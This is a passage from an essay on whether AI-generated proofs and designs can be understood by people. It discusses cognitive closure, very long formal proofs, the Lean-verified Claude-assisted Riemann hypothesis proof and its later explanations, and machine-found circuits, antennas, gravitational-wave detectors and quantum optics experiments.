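Writers throughout this debate use animals as Rees uses his chimpanzee. Chomsky uses rats, McGinn uses monkeys that can't conceive of electrons, and Vinge used a speeded-up dog. The mathematician and physicist David Wolpert uses his own dog, in an excerpt published by the Santa Fe Institute. The dog can sit on command and fetch a ball, but Wolpert suspects that it can't imagine that the metal can holding its food came from rocks. They all reason that animals can't grasp ideas that humans find easy, humans are animals too, so a mind sufficiently far above ours would have ideas that we can't grasp.

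How convincing this is depends on what separates humans from other animals. If intelligence is a matter of degree, a much greater mind could surpass humans by as much as they surpass chimpanzees. But humans may instead have crossed a threshold that other animals haven't. Boudry and colleagues compare other animals to an adding machine, which can do only what its gears allow, and humans to a universal computer. Computers descend from adding machines and mechanical looms and work by ordinary physical means, yet they aren't limited to a fixed list of tasks. If the difference between humans and chimpanzees is like that, a superintelligence would be like a faster computer with more memory, and the gap between it and humans would not be the same kind as the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

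History gives the threshold view some support. Human biology has hardly changed in 40,000 years, yet university students now learn general relativity. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth at the start of that period. The aliens might have concluded that humans, having evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, could not understand curved space-time unless their biology changed. Chimpanzees have made no comparable progress. Some apes discover new ways to crack nuts and pass them on, but there is no sign that these traditions lead to theories about why nuts crack.

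Crossing one threshold doesn't rule out another above it, though. Deutsch guesses that there isn't one, and that any true AI would be a universal explainer just as people are, but nobody has a theory of explanation precise enough to settle it. Chomsky objects that something can be infinite and still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, for example, but none of them is in Greek. In the same way, people could go on producing better and better explanations for ever without reaching explanations of another kind.

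Wolpert (2022) considers human language severely limited, and asks whether human mathematics is too, since people formulate it in language. Defenders of human minds often say that language and mathematics freed people from their biology, and Boudry and colleagues call mathematics an indefinitely extensible language. On Wolpert's view, the tools that let humans understand more than chimpanzees do could also limit what humans can understand. But it is hard to say what mathematics beyond symbols would be like. A digital AI also represents everything it knows as strings of symbols, so this limit might apply to it as well.

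The analogy also leaves out humans' ability to ask about things they cannot explain, hear an answer and say which part they didn't follow, which gives a teacher something to work with. No one can explain to a chimpanzee that there is something it doesn't understand, and chimpanzees show no sign of wondering what matter is made of. McGinn would reply that recognising a problem doesn't guarantee being able to solve it. He describes a creature that can form ideas only of things it can perceive. It might notice that some events need explaining but never understand them, because the explanation involves atoms, which it cannot perceive. This is a coherent possibility, and humans may be like that creature in some respects. Still, people know that chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory because people have the theory and have seen what chimpanzees can learn. Nobody has yet found a theory that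 another mind understands and no human can learn. The analogy makes it credible that a mind can have such limits, but it gives no way to estimate how likely human minds are to have them.

### Short truths with enormous proofs

Even people who could form every concept might meet inventions too large to survey. Mathematicians have results showing how extreme this problem can be.

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by fixed rules, so a computer can check every step. Under a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, the shortest proof of a theorem that takes *n* symbols to state might be 2 to the power of *n* symbols long, or vastly longer. There is no computable function *f*, however fast it grows, such that every theorem of length *n* has a proof no longer than *f*(*n*).

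In arithmetic, no computable function *f*(*n*) sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof for every theorem *n* symbols long. If one did, a computer could use it to decide whether any statement is a theorem. It would calculate *f*(*n*), list every string of symbols up to that length, and check whether any of them was a proof of the statement. If none was, the statement could not be a theorem. This would take absurdly long, but it would always finish with the right answer. Work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no program can do this for arithmetic.

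Kurt Gödel announced a related result in the same year. He considered a series of increasingly strong logical systems. The first deals with whole numbers, the next also with sets of whole numbers, the next with sets of those sets, and so on. Moving up a level lets mathematicians prove new theorems, and Gödel found that it also dramatically shortens the proofs of some theorems they could already prove. Let *k* be the number of lines in a theorem's shortest proof in one system, and *l* the number in the next system up. For any function *f* that the weaker system can compute, there are infinitely many theorems for which *k* is greater than *f*(*l*).

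For example, a technique of Gödel's lets one write a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in system S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". Suppose that S proves only true statements. If the sentence had a proof that short, it would be false, and S would have proved a false statement. So it has no such proof, and is therefore true. It can still be proved in S, by checking every shorter string of symbols to show that none is a proof of it. But that proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms to write them with.

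So there are short truths whose proofs, in a given system, no person could ever read. But the reader has just followed a proof of this one in a few sentences. That proof was short because it assumed that S proves only true statements, which S cannot prove about itself. A statement whose proof is unreadable in one system may have a readable proof in a stronger one, and mathematicians are free to adopt stronger systems when they have good reason to trust them. But each new system will have its own theorems with enormous proofs, so no single system will be enough.

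These results don't show that useful technologies would be like this. They prove that such theorems exist, but not how common they are among the statements anyone cares about, and someone designed the example above to have a long proof. A superintelligence couldn't write down 10¹⁰⁰ symbols either, so it couldn't discover an invention by finding such a proof. Explanations that an AI could follow but people couldn't would be shorter than that, with perhaps billions or trillions of steps. Machines already produce some proofs too long for anyone to read, but we can't tell from the theorems of 1936 whether those proofs have shorter versions. And a technology doesn't need a formal proof. Engineers can test a new engine or drug and explain its principle while leaving out nearly all the detail.

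*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) tries to draw a stronger conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It treats an AI's decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs. Since some true conjectures have no proof in a given system, it concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But any decision an AI has made came from a finite calculation, and someone could record every step, though the record might well be too long to be useful. The paper is more convincing when it argues that people will fail in practice to follow explanations they could follow given infinite time.

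### Minds with tools

Most arguments for closure consider a single brain working alone, which Boudry and colleagues think is the main mistake in these arguments. Human eyes cannot see ultraviolet light, but people can study it with instruments that convert it into something visible. Writing similarly extends memory, and mathematics extends reasoning. Nobody could work out the behaviour of the Earth's climate in their head, so scientists study it with equations and computers. They also rely on each other, through what Keil called chains of deference.

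People can combine these aids and keep inventing new ones. Boudry and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who says that a question is permanently beyond humans. That person would have to show that no combination of tools, including tools nobody has invented yet, would bring people any closer to an answer. Nobody has come close to showing this for any question. But it would be impossible to show even if closure were real, so the lack of proof is only mild evidence against closure. Placing the burden of proof on one's opponents also doesn't help predict what a superintelligence will invent.

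Boudry and colleagues expect people to find further understanding gradually harder rather than suddenly reach a limit. Each step would take more effort, but no particular step would be impossible. For people today, this may differ little from a hard limit. If a brilliant student needed sixty years to learn a theory, almost nobody would understand it, even though it was within human mental capacity.

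One objection is that tools may give people results without insight. Boudry and colleagues accept that this can happen, and they distinguish two kinds of access to part of the world. People have *representational access* if they can develop an accurate theory of it, and *imaginative access* if they can also grasp that theory intuitively. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) had already used this distinction against McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*.

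Hardly anyone can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, but people can still work out facts about it. Sliding a square out of its plane produces a cube. The cube has two copies of the square's four corners, making eight. It has two copies of the square's four edges, plus four new edges traced by the moving corners, making twelve. Sliding a cube in a fourth direction works the same way and gives 16 corners and 32 edges. Anyone who can follow this reasoning knows something true about tesseracts and can explain why it is true.

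Quantum mechanics is a harder case. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understood it. Physicists can also describe the same quantum state in different mathematical ways. One uses waves with complex numbers, and another uses something close to an ordinary probability distribution, except that some values can be negative. Both give the same predictions, and physicists don't try to agree on which is the true picture.

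Chomsky thinks science took this turn much earlier. Galileo and his successors considered a theory intelligible only if a skilled craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, through parts pushing on one another. In Newton's theory of gravity, the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space, an idea Newton himself called an absurdity. Later scientists stopped worrying about this problem. In Chomsky's view, they gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

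No one can picture what quantum mechanics describes, but requiring a mental picture is too strict a standard for understanding. By that standard, people have failed to understand gravity for over three hundred years, yet they have sent spacecraft to other planets. Ylikoski's test is whether someone can say what would happen if things were different, and physicists can do this very well for gravity and increasingly for quantum mechanics. Boudry and colleagues describe how students start by trusting the mathematics and calculating even trivial results step by step. Experts can often tell roughly what the answer should be before doing the full calculation, and sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why. They develop this intuition partly through analogies. Familiarity with ordinary waves, for example, makes some quantum behaviour much less strange. Physicists can explain quantum mechanics,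 challenge it and build on it, so they understand it in the sense that matters here.

Boudry and colleagues also argue from history that theories that seem incomprehensible today may become familiar. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space, and now children learn both at school. However, this evidence has a selection effect. Humans thought of all these theories, so each was already within reach of at least one human mind, which may not be true of an AI's theories.

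An AI that invents things would also be a different kind of tool from the computers scientists use now. A climate scientist who can't do a model's calculations by hand still chooses what to put into the model, changes one assumption at a time and works out why the result has moved. The scientist understands more about the climate because of the computer. If an AI chose the questions, built the model and reported only which device to build, people would have a working device but no better idea of why it worked. Boudry and colleagues themselves allow that only a few people, and eventually nobody, may be able to understand some future theories.

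## Mathematical proofs that were checked before anyone understood them

Mathematicians already have results that they verified before they could explain them, because a computer can check a proof of any length. If AI is going to produce things that nobody can understand, mathematics is a good place to look for early examples and to see whether understanding came later.

### Two proofs from before modern AI

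The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Their proof assumes that some maps need five colours and considers one with the fewest countries. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 small arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, their computer found a way to shrink any map containing it to a smaller map that would still need five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

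The outline of the four colour proof is easy to follow, but the computer's part took more than a thousand hours of machine time, so nobody could work through it by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, and that trusting this one was more like trusting an experiment. Other critics accepted the theorem but complained that a long list of cases didn't explain why four colours are enough. In the 1990s another team cut the list to 633 cases, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer checked every step, including those that people had previously checked by hand. This largely dealt with Tymoczko's worry about trust, but not with the other critics' complaint, because the proof was still a list of hundreds of cases.

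The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof of 2016 is a more extreme example. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The problem asks whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The first claim is easy to check, because a short program can test a colouring. Proving the second meant ruling out every colouring of 7,825 numbers. There are 2 to the power of 7,825 of these, a number more than 2,300 digits long. Symmetries and other shortcuts reduced this to just under a trillion cases, which a supercomputer checked in about two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes.

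Mathematicians again complained that they knew the result, that the colouring fails at 7,825, but not what was special about that number. Perhaps nothing is, and the proof is long because no short one exists. The theorems about enormous proofs allow for that possibility but don't establish whether it is true here.

In both of these proofs, people understood the whole plan. They had decided which cases to check and knew why checking them would complete the proof. The part they couldn't read was routine work that they had designed themselves.

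The opposite problem also occurs, when an author understands a proof that nobody else can judge. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, asked a community of computer-proof enthusiasts to check one of his proofs. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, no one else knew the area well enough to be sure the argument was right. After half a year of work, the community confirmed that it was. Mathematics had therefore become hard to survey even without AI.

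### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to one million are, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Mathematicians have had good formulas for estimating the number of primes since Gauss. His method gives about 78,627 primes up to one million, 129 more than the true figure of 78,498, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 when counting to one million. Riemann's original claim was that, apart from some well-understood exceptions,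 every point where a function called zeta equals zero lies on a single line.

Earlier in 2026, Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but it found a partial result about zeta, and Anthropic had two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, study the work to find out what it meant. On 6 October, the day of its mass release of results, OpenAI announced a proof of the "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros. Researchers who examined the proof found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with a lot of them without putting them together.

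Alpöge started working on the full hypothesis in earnest the same day, using a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. The breakthrough came on 15 November, and by the next day the method also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of functions related to zeta. This timeline comes from HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

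The approach builds on the work of a human mathematician, Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. In simplified form, his method counts the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that equals zero several times over at each one, as (*x* − 2)³ does three times over at *x* = 2. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if it equals zero *m* times over at each of *N* solutions, *N* × *m* cannot exceed *d*. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 that equals zero ten times over at each solution allows at most ten solutions.

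Mathematicians usually work out how many times over a polynomial vanishes by differentiating it repeatedly, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. In a four-page note about the proof, Alpöge describes the substitute, a long chain of operations called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift does the job of one repeat in Stepanov's argument. Alpöge had tried out the ideas in a simplified version of the problem and steered the work towards the right setting. Claude then proposed using a chain of √*X* lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, and Alpöge expected that line alone to astonish other mathematicians.

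Alpöge acknowledged that Claude had gone further than he could follow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a footnote in which he warned that his account of Claude's parts of the argument, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the partnership to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. When Alpöge published the note on 20 November, he did not yet know in any detail how Claude had completed the last part of the argument.

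### Certified in a day

Alpöge published the proof as 175,187 files of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, and did not publish an ordinary paper. The files contain 17,374,215 lines, which is probably more Lean than people had written in the language's history, according to Understanding AI. Alpöge also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages that was too messy to release, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure. On 23 November Alpöge said that it had been a joke and that he finds large numbers extremely funny, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

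Computers could check the code using a small program called the kernel, which goes through a Lean proof and rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms or earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written separate versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Unlike a language model, the kernel applies fixed rules without guesswork.

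On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. (Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several checkers, two of which had been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran further checks. One checker accepted the proof in under 28 minutes and another in about three and a quarter minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the code assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

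Software cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. A proof of a weaker statement with the same name would pass the same tests. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* lists what the certifiers checked: whether the problem was stated properly, whether the code compiled, whether the theorem it proved matched the intended one, and whether the proof was valid. Stating the problem properly needed human judgement, but only a little, since the hypothesis takes a few lines to state in Lean and Mathlib already contained it. People had to understand the question to verify the answer, but not any of the 17 million lines of the proof.

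### Getting from 17 million lines to an explanation

Someone who reads Lean at ten seconds a line would need about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work, to read the original proof. They would need a little over five weeks to read the shortest version published that month.

| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's release, 20 November | About 17.4 million | About 48,000 hours (24 working years) |
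| More readable version, 25 November | About 300,000 | About 830 hours (five working months) |
| Compact version, 25 November | About 76,000 | About 210 hours (five working weeks) |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced both of the shorter versions with Claude, five days after the original came out. The compact one is 99.6% shorter and proves the same five main statements, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Its count of 76,000 lines excludes comments and blank lines, which slightly exaggerates the reduction but can't explain a factor of more than 200. Most of the original was unnecessary, and Alpöge had already said that the code was "full of garbage". An AI searching for a proof has no particular reason to look for a short one, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) suggests that this one had tried many approaches. Once a proof exists,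 people or machines can cut it freely, because a computer can check within minutes whether they have cut too much.

But a person could confirm that each of the 76,000 lines follows from the ones before without understanding the argument. The version that Sernau's team wrote for readability is four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof isn't the easiest to learn from. Human readers need to know which steps matter, what each object is for and why anyone would think of it, and explaining this takes space.

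Siniša Slijepčević, who leads a team at the University of Zagreb, said in Srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that at least ten explanations of the basic ideas in ordinary mathematical language appeared within 24 hours, including one by his team. But they covered only the top 15 to 20% of the proof. The most valuable ideas seemed to lie in the construction of the chain of theta lifts, or "theta tower", which he compared to a very deep hole that had to be dug out layer by layer. Several dozen AI agents worked through it for four days, while mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to stop them getting lost. The team produced a readable account of the whole proof, in a clearer order than the original.

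They also found that some of the key steps rely on results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, which the code didn't mention. So the proof looked alien at least partly because it used ordinary human mathematics without references.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a guide that sets out the basic argument in 15 steps. With help from Claude and two other AI systems, he had drafted 265 pages by 22 November, although several intermediate results still lacked proofs that people could readily follow. Two other expositions run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI wrote much of both, and no person had independently reviewed either in full by the end of November. According to Root.cz, the proof connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that surprised people, and a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but also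 limited in size. This combination is useful because it leaves few possibilities. For example, the only whole number strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,000 is zero.

On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that the note builds on Alpöge's code, Sernau's shorter version and Rubinstein's guide, and leaves out the computational detail to show the underlying mechanism. The note can give a specialist the idea of the proof, but it can't replace the proof itself.

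Slijepčević said that by early December people understood the proof's key elements well, and that a professional mathematician could read and check all of it but would probably need several years. That is far longer than the five weeks of reading in the table, which suggests how much work understanding takes beyond reading. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London had predicted that mathematicians working together could get a readable version under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Within about two weeks there were versions of 500 to 1,000 pages, so even the optimistic end of his prediction was about right.

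On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof's method to further families of zeta functions, taking three outside theorems as given. By 6 December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had praised this one as historic but said that formal verification was not enough and that mathematicians must also understand it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). The institute's rules also require publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

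Slijepčević hopes for a more elegant proof rather than just a good account of the existing one. Mathematicians call a proof "from the Book" when it is so elegant that it shows the real reason a statement is true, and they agree that Claude and Alpöge's proof isn't one. Several beautiful partial proofs of the hypothesis each lack one or two pieces, and one plan is to search the existing proof for an idea that would fill one of those gaps.

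### The proof that did not use AI

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a different proof of the same hypothesis after almost 12 years of work. Masullo had avoided AI, partly because he worried that a model might reuse his ideas without crediting him. He released the manuscript of about 940 pages early because of Alpöge's news, and said it was not ready to submit to a journal.

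Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, at first called the proof credible and without major gaps. Ravi Vakil, also at Stanford, later reported that several people using AI had found possible problems in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. Until Masullo deals with those problems, nobody knows whether the proof works.

If it does, mathematicians will have two unrelated explanations of the same fact, and the human one may well teach them more. But the human proof is also hard to read. Masullo's manuscript is 940 pages, about as long as the written accounts of the machine's proof, and specialists would normally need months to check it. In early December, nobody had verified Masullo's proof, though he could explain it, and people were still working out how to explain Alpöge's, which computers had already verified.

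### What mathematicians wanted from the proof

Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, so learning only that it was true added little to what mathematicians already believed. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard of the University of Oxford, a Fields medallist. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Maynard was "super excited" by the proof and expected it to lead to great understanding, but he also told reporters that it was "slightly unsatisfying" for it to come from AI. Terence Tao of UCLA had explained in March that people prize such problems because they are fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two existing areas. The link with elliptic curves and theta functions may be such a connection, but according to Understanding AI, it was still impossible to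 tell in late November whether the proof would give mathematicians ideas they could use elsewhere.

Conrad thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal found Alpöge's note messy and said he should have explained the proof better before making it public, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. The custom they were defending is a good one, because an author who explains a proof saves readers a great deal of work and usually learns something too. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one participant pointed out that a machine's proof can pass every test and still lack the insight that people gain while finding one. Mathematicians trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example, have built a large body of deep theory even though they have failed to prove it.

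Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells students that the goal is to understand, not to be first, but he defended Alpöge in a blog post quoted by Hindustan Times. He used the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. Calegari said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof in it and taken it off the shelf, without pretending to have written it in the usual way. He wrote that proving something and understanding the proof "are now clearly two quite different things", and added, "Now the work on RH can begin."

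Events over the next two weeks favour Calegari. Dozens of people started work on the proof as soon as they could download it, and by early December they had explained more of it than Alpöge could plausibly have managed alone in that time. But Conrad also objected to who does that work, because Alpöge's name is on the theorem and other people wrote most of the pages that explain it. It also helped that this was the most famous problem in mathematics, since hardly anyone would set aside their own work to go through 17 million lines about an obscure one.

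Eugenia Cheng went further and denied that the proof was mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a feat of engineering but have nothing to do with mountaineering. The comparison is fair if the point of mathematics is the work of finding a proof. But people who have since gone through this one have found approaches to the problem that they didn't know about, and they can now pursue those approaches themselves.

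### Why the proof was so hard to follow

A proof of 17 million lines of code that its own author could not explain is weaker support for premise 2 than it first appears. The first form of a machine's proof can be far longer than it needs to be, and in this case the extra length was most of the obstacle. The proof was too large to survey, and most people who looked at it were also missing background, since few mathematicians know much about theta lifts. Nobody has reported a step that specialists could not follow once they reached it. That is some evidence against cognitive closure here, but weak evidence about a superintelligence, because Claude was working on a question that people had asked, with a library of mathematics that people had written, using an approach that went back to 1969.

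Claude also helped cut the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000, AI agents did most of the investigating in Zagreb, and AI wrote much of the longest explanations. Mathematicians directed that work and could check the shortened code with software they trust, but they have no such software for the explanations, so they still have to read those themselves.

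## Machine-made designs that engineers and players had to learn from

Engineers can test a device by switching it on, and players can test a strategy by seeing whether it wins, even if they don't understand why it works. This makes a puzzling design easier to verify than a long proof, but it also gives users less reason to work out why the design succeeds. Computers have produced such designs for about thirty years, long enough to see how experts have interpreted them.

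### A circuit and an antenna

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. Such an algorithm starts with random designs, keeps the best, varies and combines them, and repeats this for many generations. Thompson tested every candidate on a real chip that software could rewire. The winning circuit had no clock, the regular pulse that normally synchronizes the parts of a digital circuit. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them.

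Engineers usually treat the parts of a digital chip as perfect switches, either on or off, but the algorithm could exploit anything the silicon did, probably including faint electrical influences between neighbouring cells. Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later explained much of the circuit's behaviour, though the unconnected cells remained the hardest part. The circuit also depended on the temperature and on the patch of silicon where it had evolved, so someone who knew only that it worked would not have known that it might fail under other conditions.

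The antennas that NASA flew on its three small Space Technology 5 satellites in 2006 were odd in a more harmless way. Each was a short wire bent like a mangled paper clip, and an evolutionary algorithm had chosen the bends. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the team changed the program's requirements and had new prototypes within a month. Nobody can look at the wire and see why it has those angles, and there may be no reason for a particular bend except that the whole combination met the specification. But the equations of electromagnetism predict how any bent wire will transmit, so how the antennas worked was never in doubt.

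### Chips that look random

Radio-frequency chips handle the fast signals in phones and radar, and engineers usually assemble their metal structures from shapes they already know. In December 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University published a different method. The group divided the available area into a grid of small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a ten-by-ten grid allows about 10³⁰ patterns. The group then trained a neural network to predict how any pattern would affect a signal. Because the network is much faster than an ordinary simulation, a program could use it to search through enormous numbers of patterns.

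The resulting shapes look random. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand them, although they can work better than conventional ones. This is true in the sense that an engineer can't divide the pattern into familiar parts and say what each part does. But a computer can calculate what would happen if one square were missing, using equations that physicists have known since the nineteenth century. By Ylikoski's what-if test, an engineer with a computer understands quite a lot about the chip. The engineer still lacks a description short enough to keep in mind, and for some patterns there may not be one.

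### Gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists have gone further in explaining a set of machine-made designs for detecting gravitational waves. These waves are tiny distortions of space that spread from events such as collisions between black holes. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, each shaped like an L with arms four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the lengths of the two arms by different amounts, and physicists detect the difference using laser light that bounces along the arms.

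There are more than 100 million ways to lay out a detector with ten mirrors and beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam). People had explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*. To search the rest, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, simulated a grid of beam splitters with mirrors around each one and let their program, Urania, adjust every component. Making a mirror almost transparent has nearly the same effect as removing it, so adjusting a single grid can produce a vast number of layouts. The largest grid had 463 adjustable numbers. Urania ran a thousand searches in parallel and used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

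The program found about 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors, even after the team had optimised Voyager's settings. The best all-purpose design was up to 4.2 times as sensitive. For signals from the aftermath of neutron star collisions, the best design was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can pick up the same event 4.1 times as far away, so it covers nearly 69 times the volume of space and should detect about 69 times as many events.

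In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the Detection of Gravity Waves* (2025), Rana Adhikari recalled that these designs were at first "really not comprehensible by people" and had no symmetry or beauty. Much of their complexity turned out to be unnecessary. The team set each component in turn to its most transparent or most reflective, and left it that way if the detector's sensitivity hardly changed. This removed most of the lasers, and the physicists then simplified the most promising designs further by hand.

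They explained three designs in detail. In LIGO, a beam splitter at the corner of the L divides one laser beam between the arms. Most of the designs they examined feed laser light into each arm separately and combine it at the corner. This arrangement responds to a gravitational wave in the same way but can use weaker lasers. The all-purpose design uses two of 36 watts, compared with Voyager's one of 152 watts. The two lasers would have to stay in step extremely precisely, which may be too hard with current technology, though splitting a single laser might avoid the problem.

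Many of the designs also use the pressure of light. Light that hits a suspended mirror moves it very slightly, which changes the distance the light travels. The design for detecting exploding stars places mirrors weighing only ten grams inside a ring of others, where this effect amplifies the signal about a thousand times while adding little noise. Physicists already knew the effect as an "optical spring", but nobody had used it in quite this way.

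The design for detecting the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was the least intuitive of the three. To make it simple enough to explain, the team accepted a version half as sensitive as the original. An observatory that cared only about results would therefore have a reason to choose the original, even though people didn't understand it.

The rest of the collection is less well understood. Nanowerk (2025) reported in April, sixteen months after the preprint, that many of the machine's tricks were still "completely alien" to the researchers. They had published the whole collection so other physicists could study it.

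### The program that exceeded its limit

Mario Krenn, one of the designers of Urania, had an earlier and more complete success with quantum optics. He describes it in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising solutions by machines. In March 2014 Krenn, then a doctoral student, wrote a program that combined virtual versions of his laboratory equipment to find new ways to entangle photons, which are particles of light. Entangled photons have linked properties. For example, two photons might both turn out to be red, both green or both blue, which gives three linked possibilities.

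Krenn gave the program two crystals, each of which could produce one such pair. Each pair had three possibilities, so he assumed the program could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9. A week later it had found an arrangement with ten.

Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, discussed the result for a few days before they understood it. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, all four photons could come from the first crystal or all four from the second, and nothing about the photons revealed which, so their origin became another property that could be entangled. The physicist Leonard Mandel had used a similar technique in a famous experiment in the early 1990s, but Krenn had not known about it, and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement.

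Once Krenn and his colleagues understood the trick, they could immediately apply it to other cases by hand. They also noticed that the number of ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs was 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked up the sequence in an online encyclopedia of number sequences and found that it came from graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Four points can be joined by six lines, and there is only one way to sort those lines into three pairs so that the lines in each pair don't share a point. With six points there are six ways to do the equivalent, and with eight there are 6,240.

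After several more months of work, physicists could translate questions about quantum experiments into graph theory, answer them there and translate the answers back. By 2023 several groups had tested some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory. Describing experiments as graphs also made later machine designs easier to understand. Scientific American reported that the first program's results had taken days or even weeks to understand, whereas people could follow those of its successor, Theseus, almost immediately.

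### When the strange part is a mistake

A design can also puzzle experts because it is flawed. When Krenn and colleagues tested a simulated detector at too few frequencies, Urania found designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies and useless between them. Some of the simplified designs had unacceptable noise from the heat in their mirrors, so the team had to lengthen parts of the detectors and optimise them again. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* noted that people were still "doing a lot of baby-sitting". The headline's claim that the experiments work is too strong for the detectors, which Krenn and colleagues had tested only in simulation.

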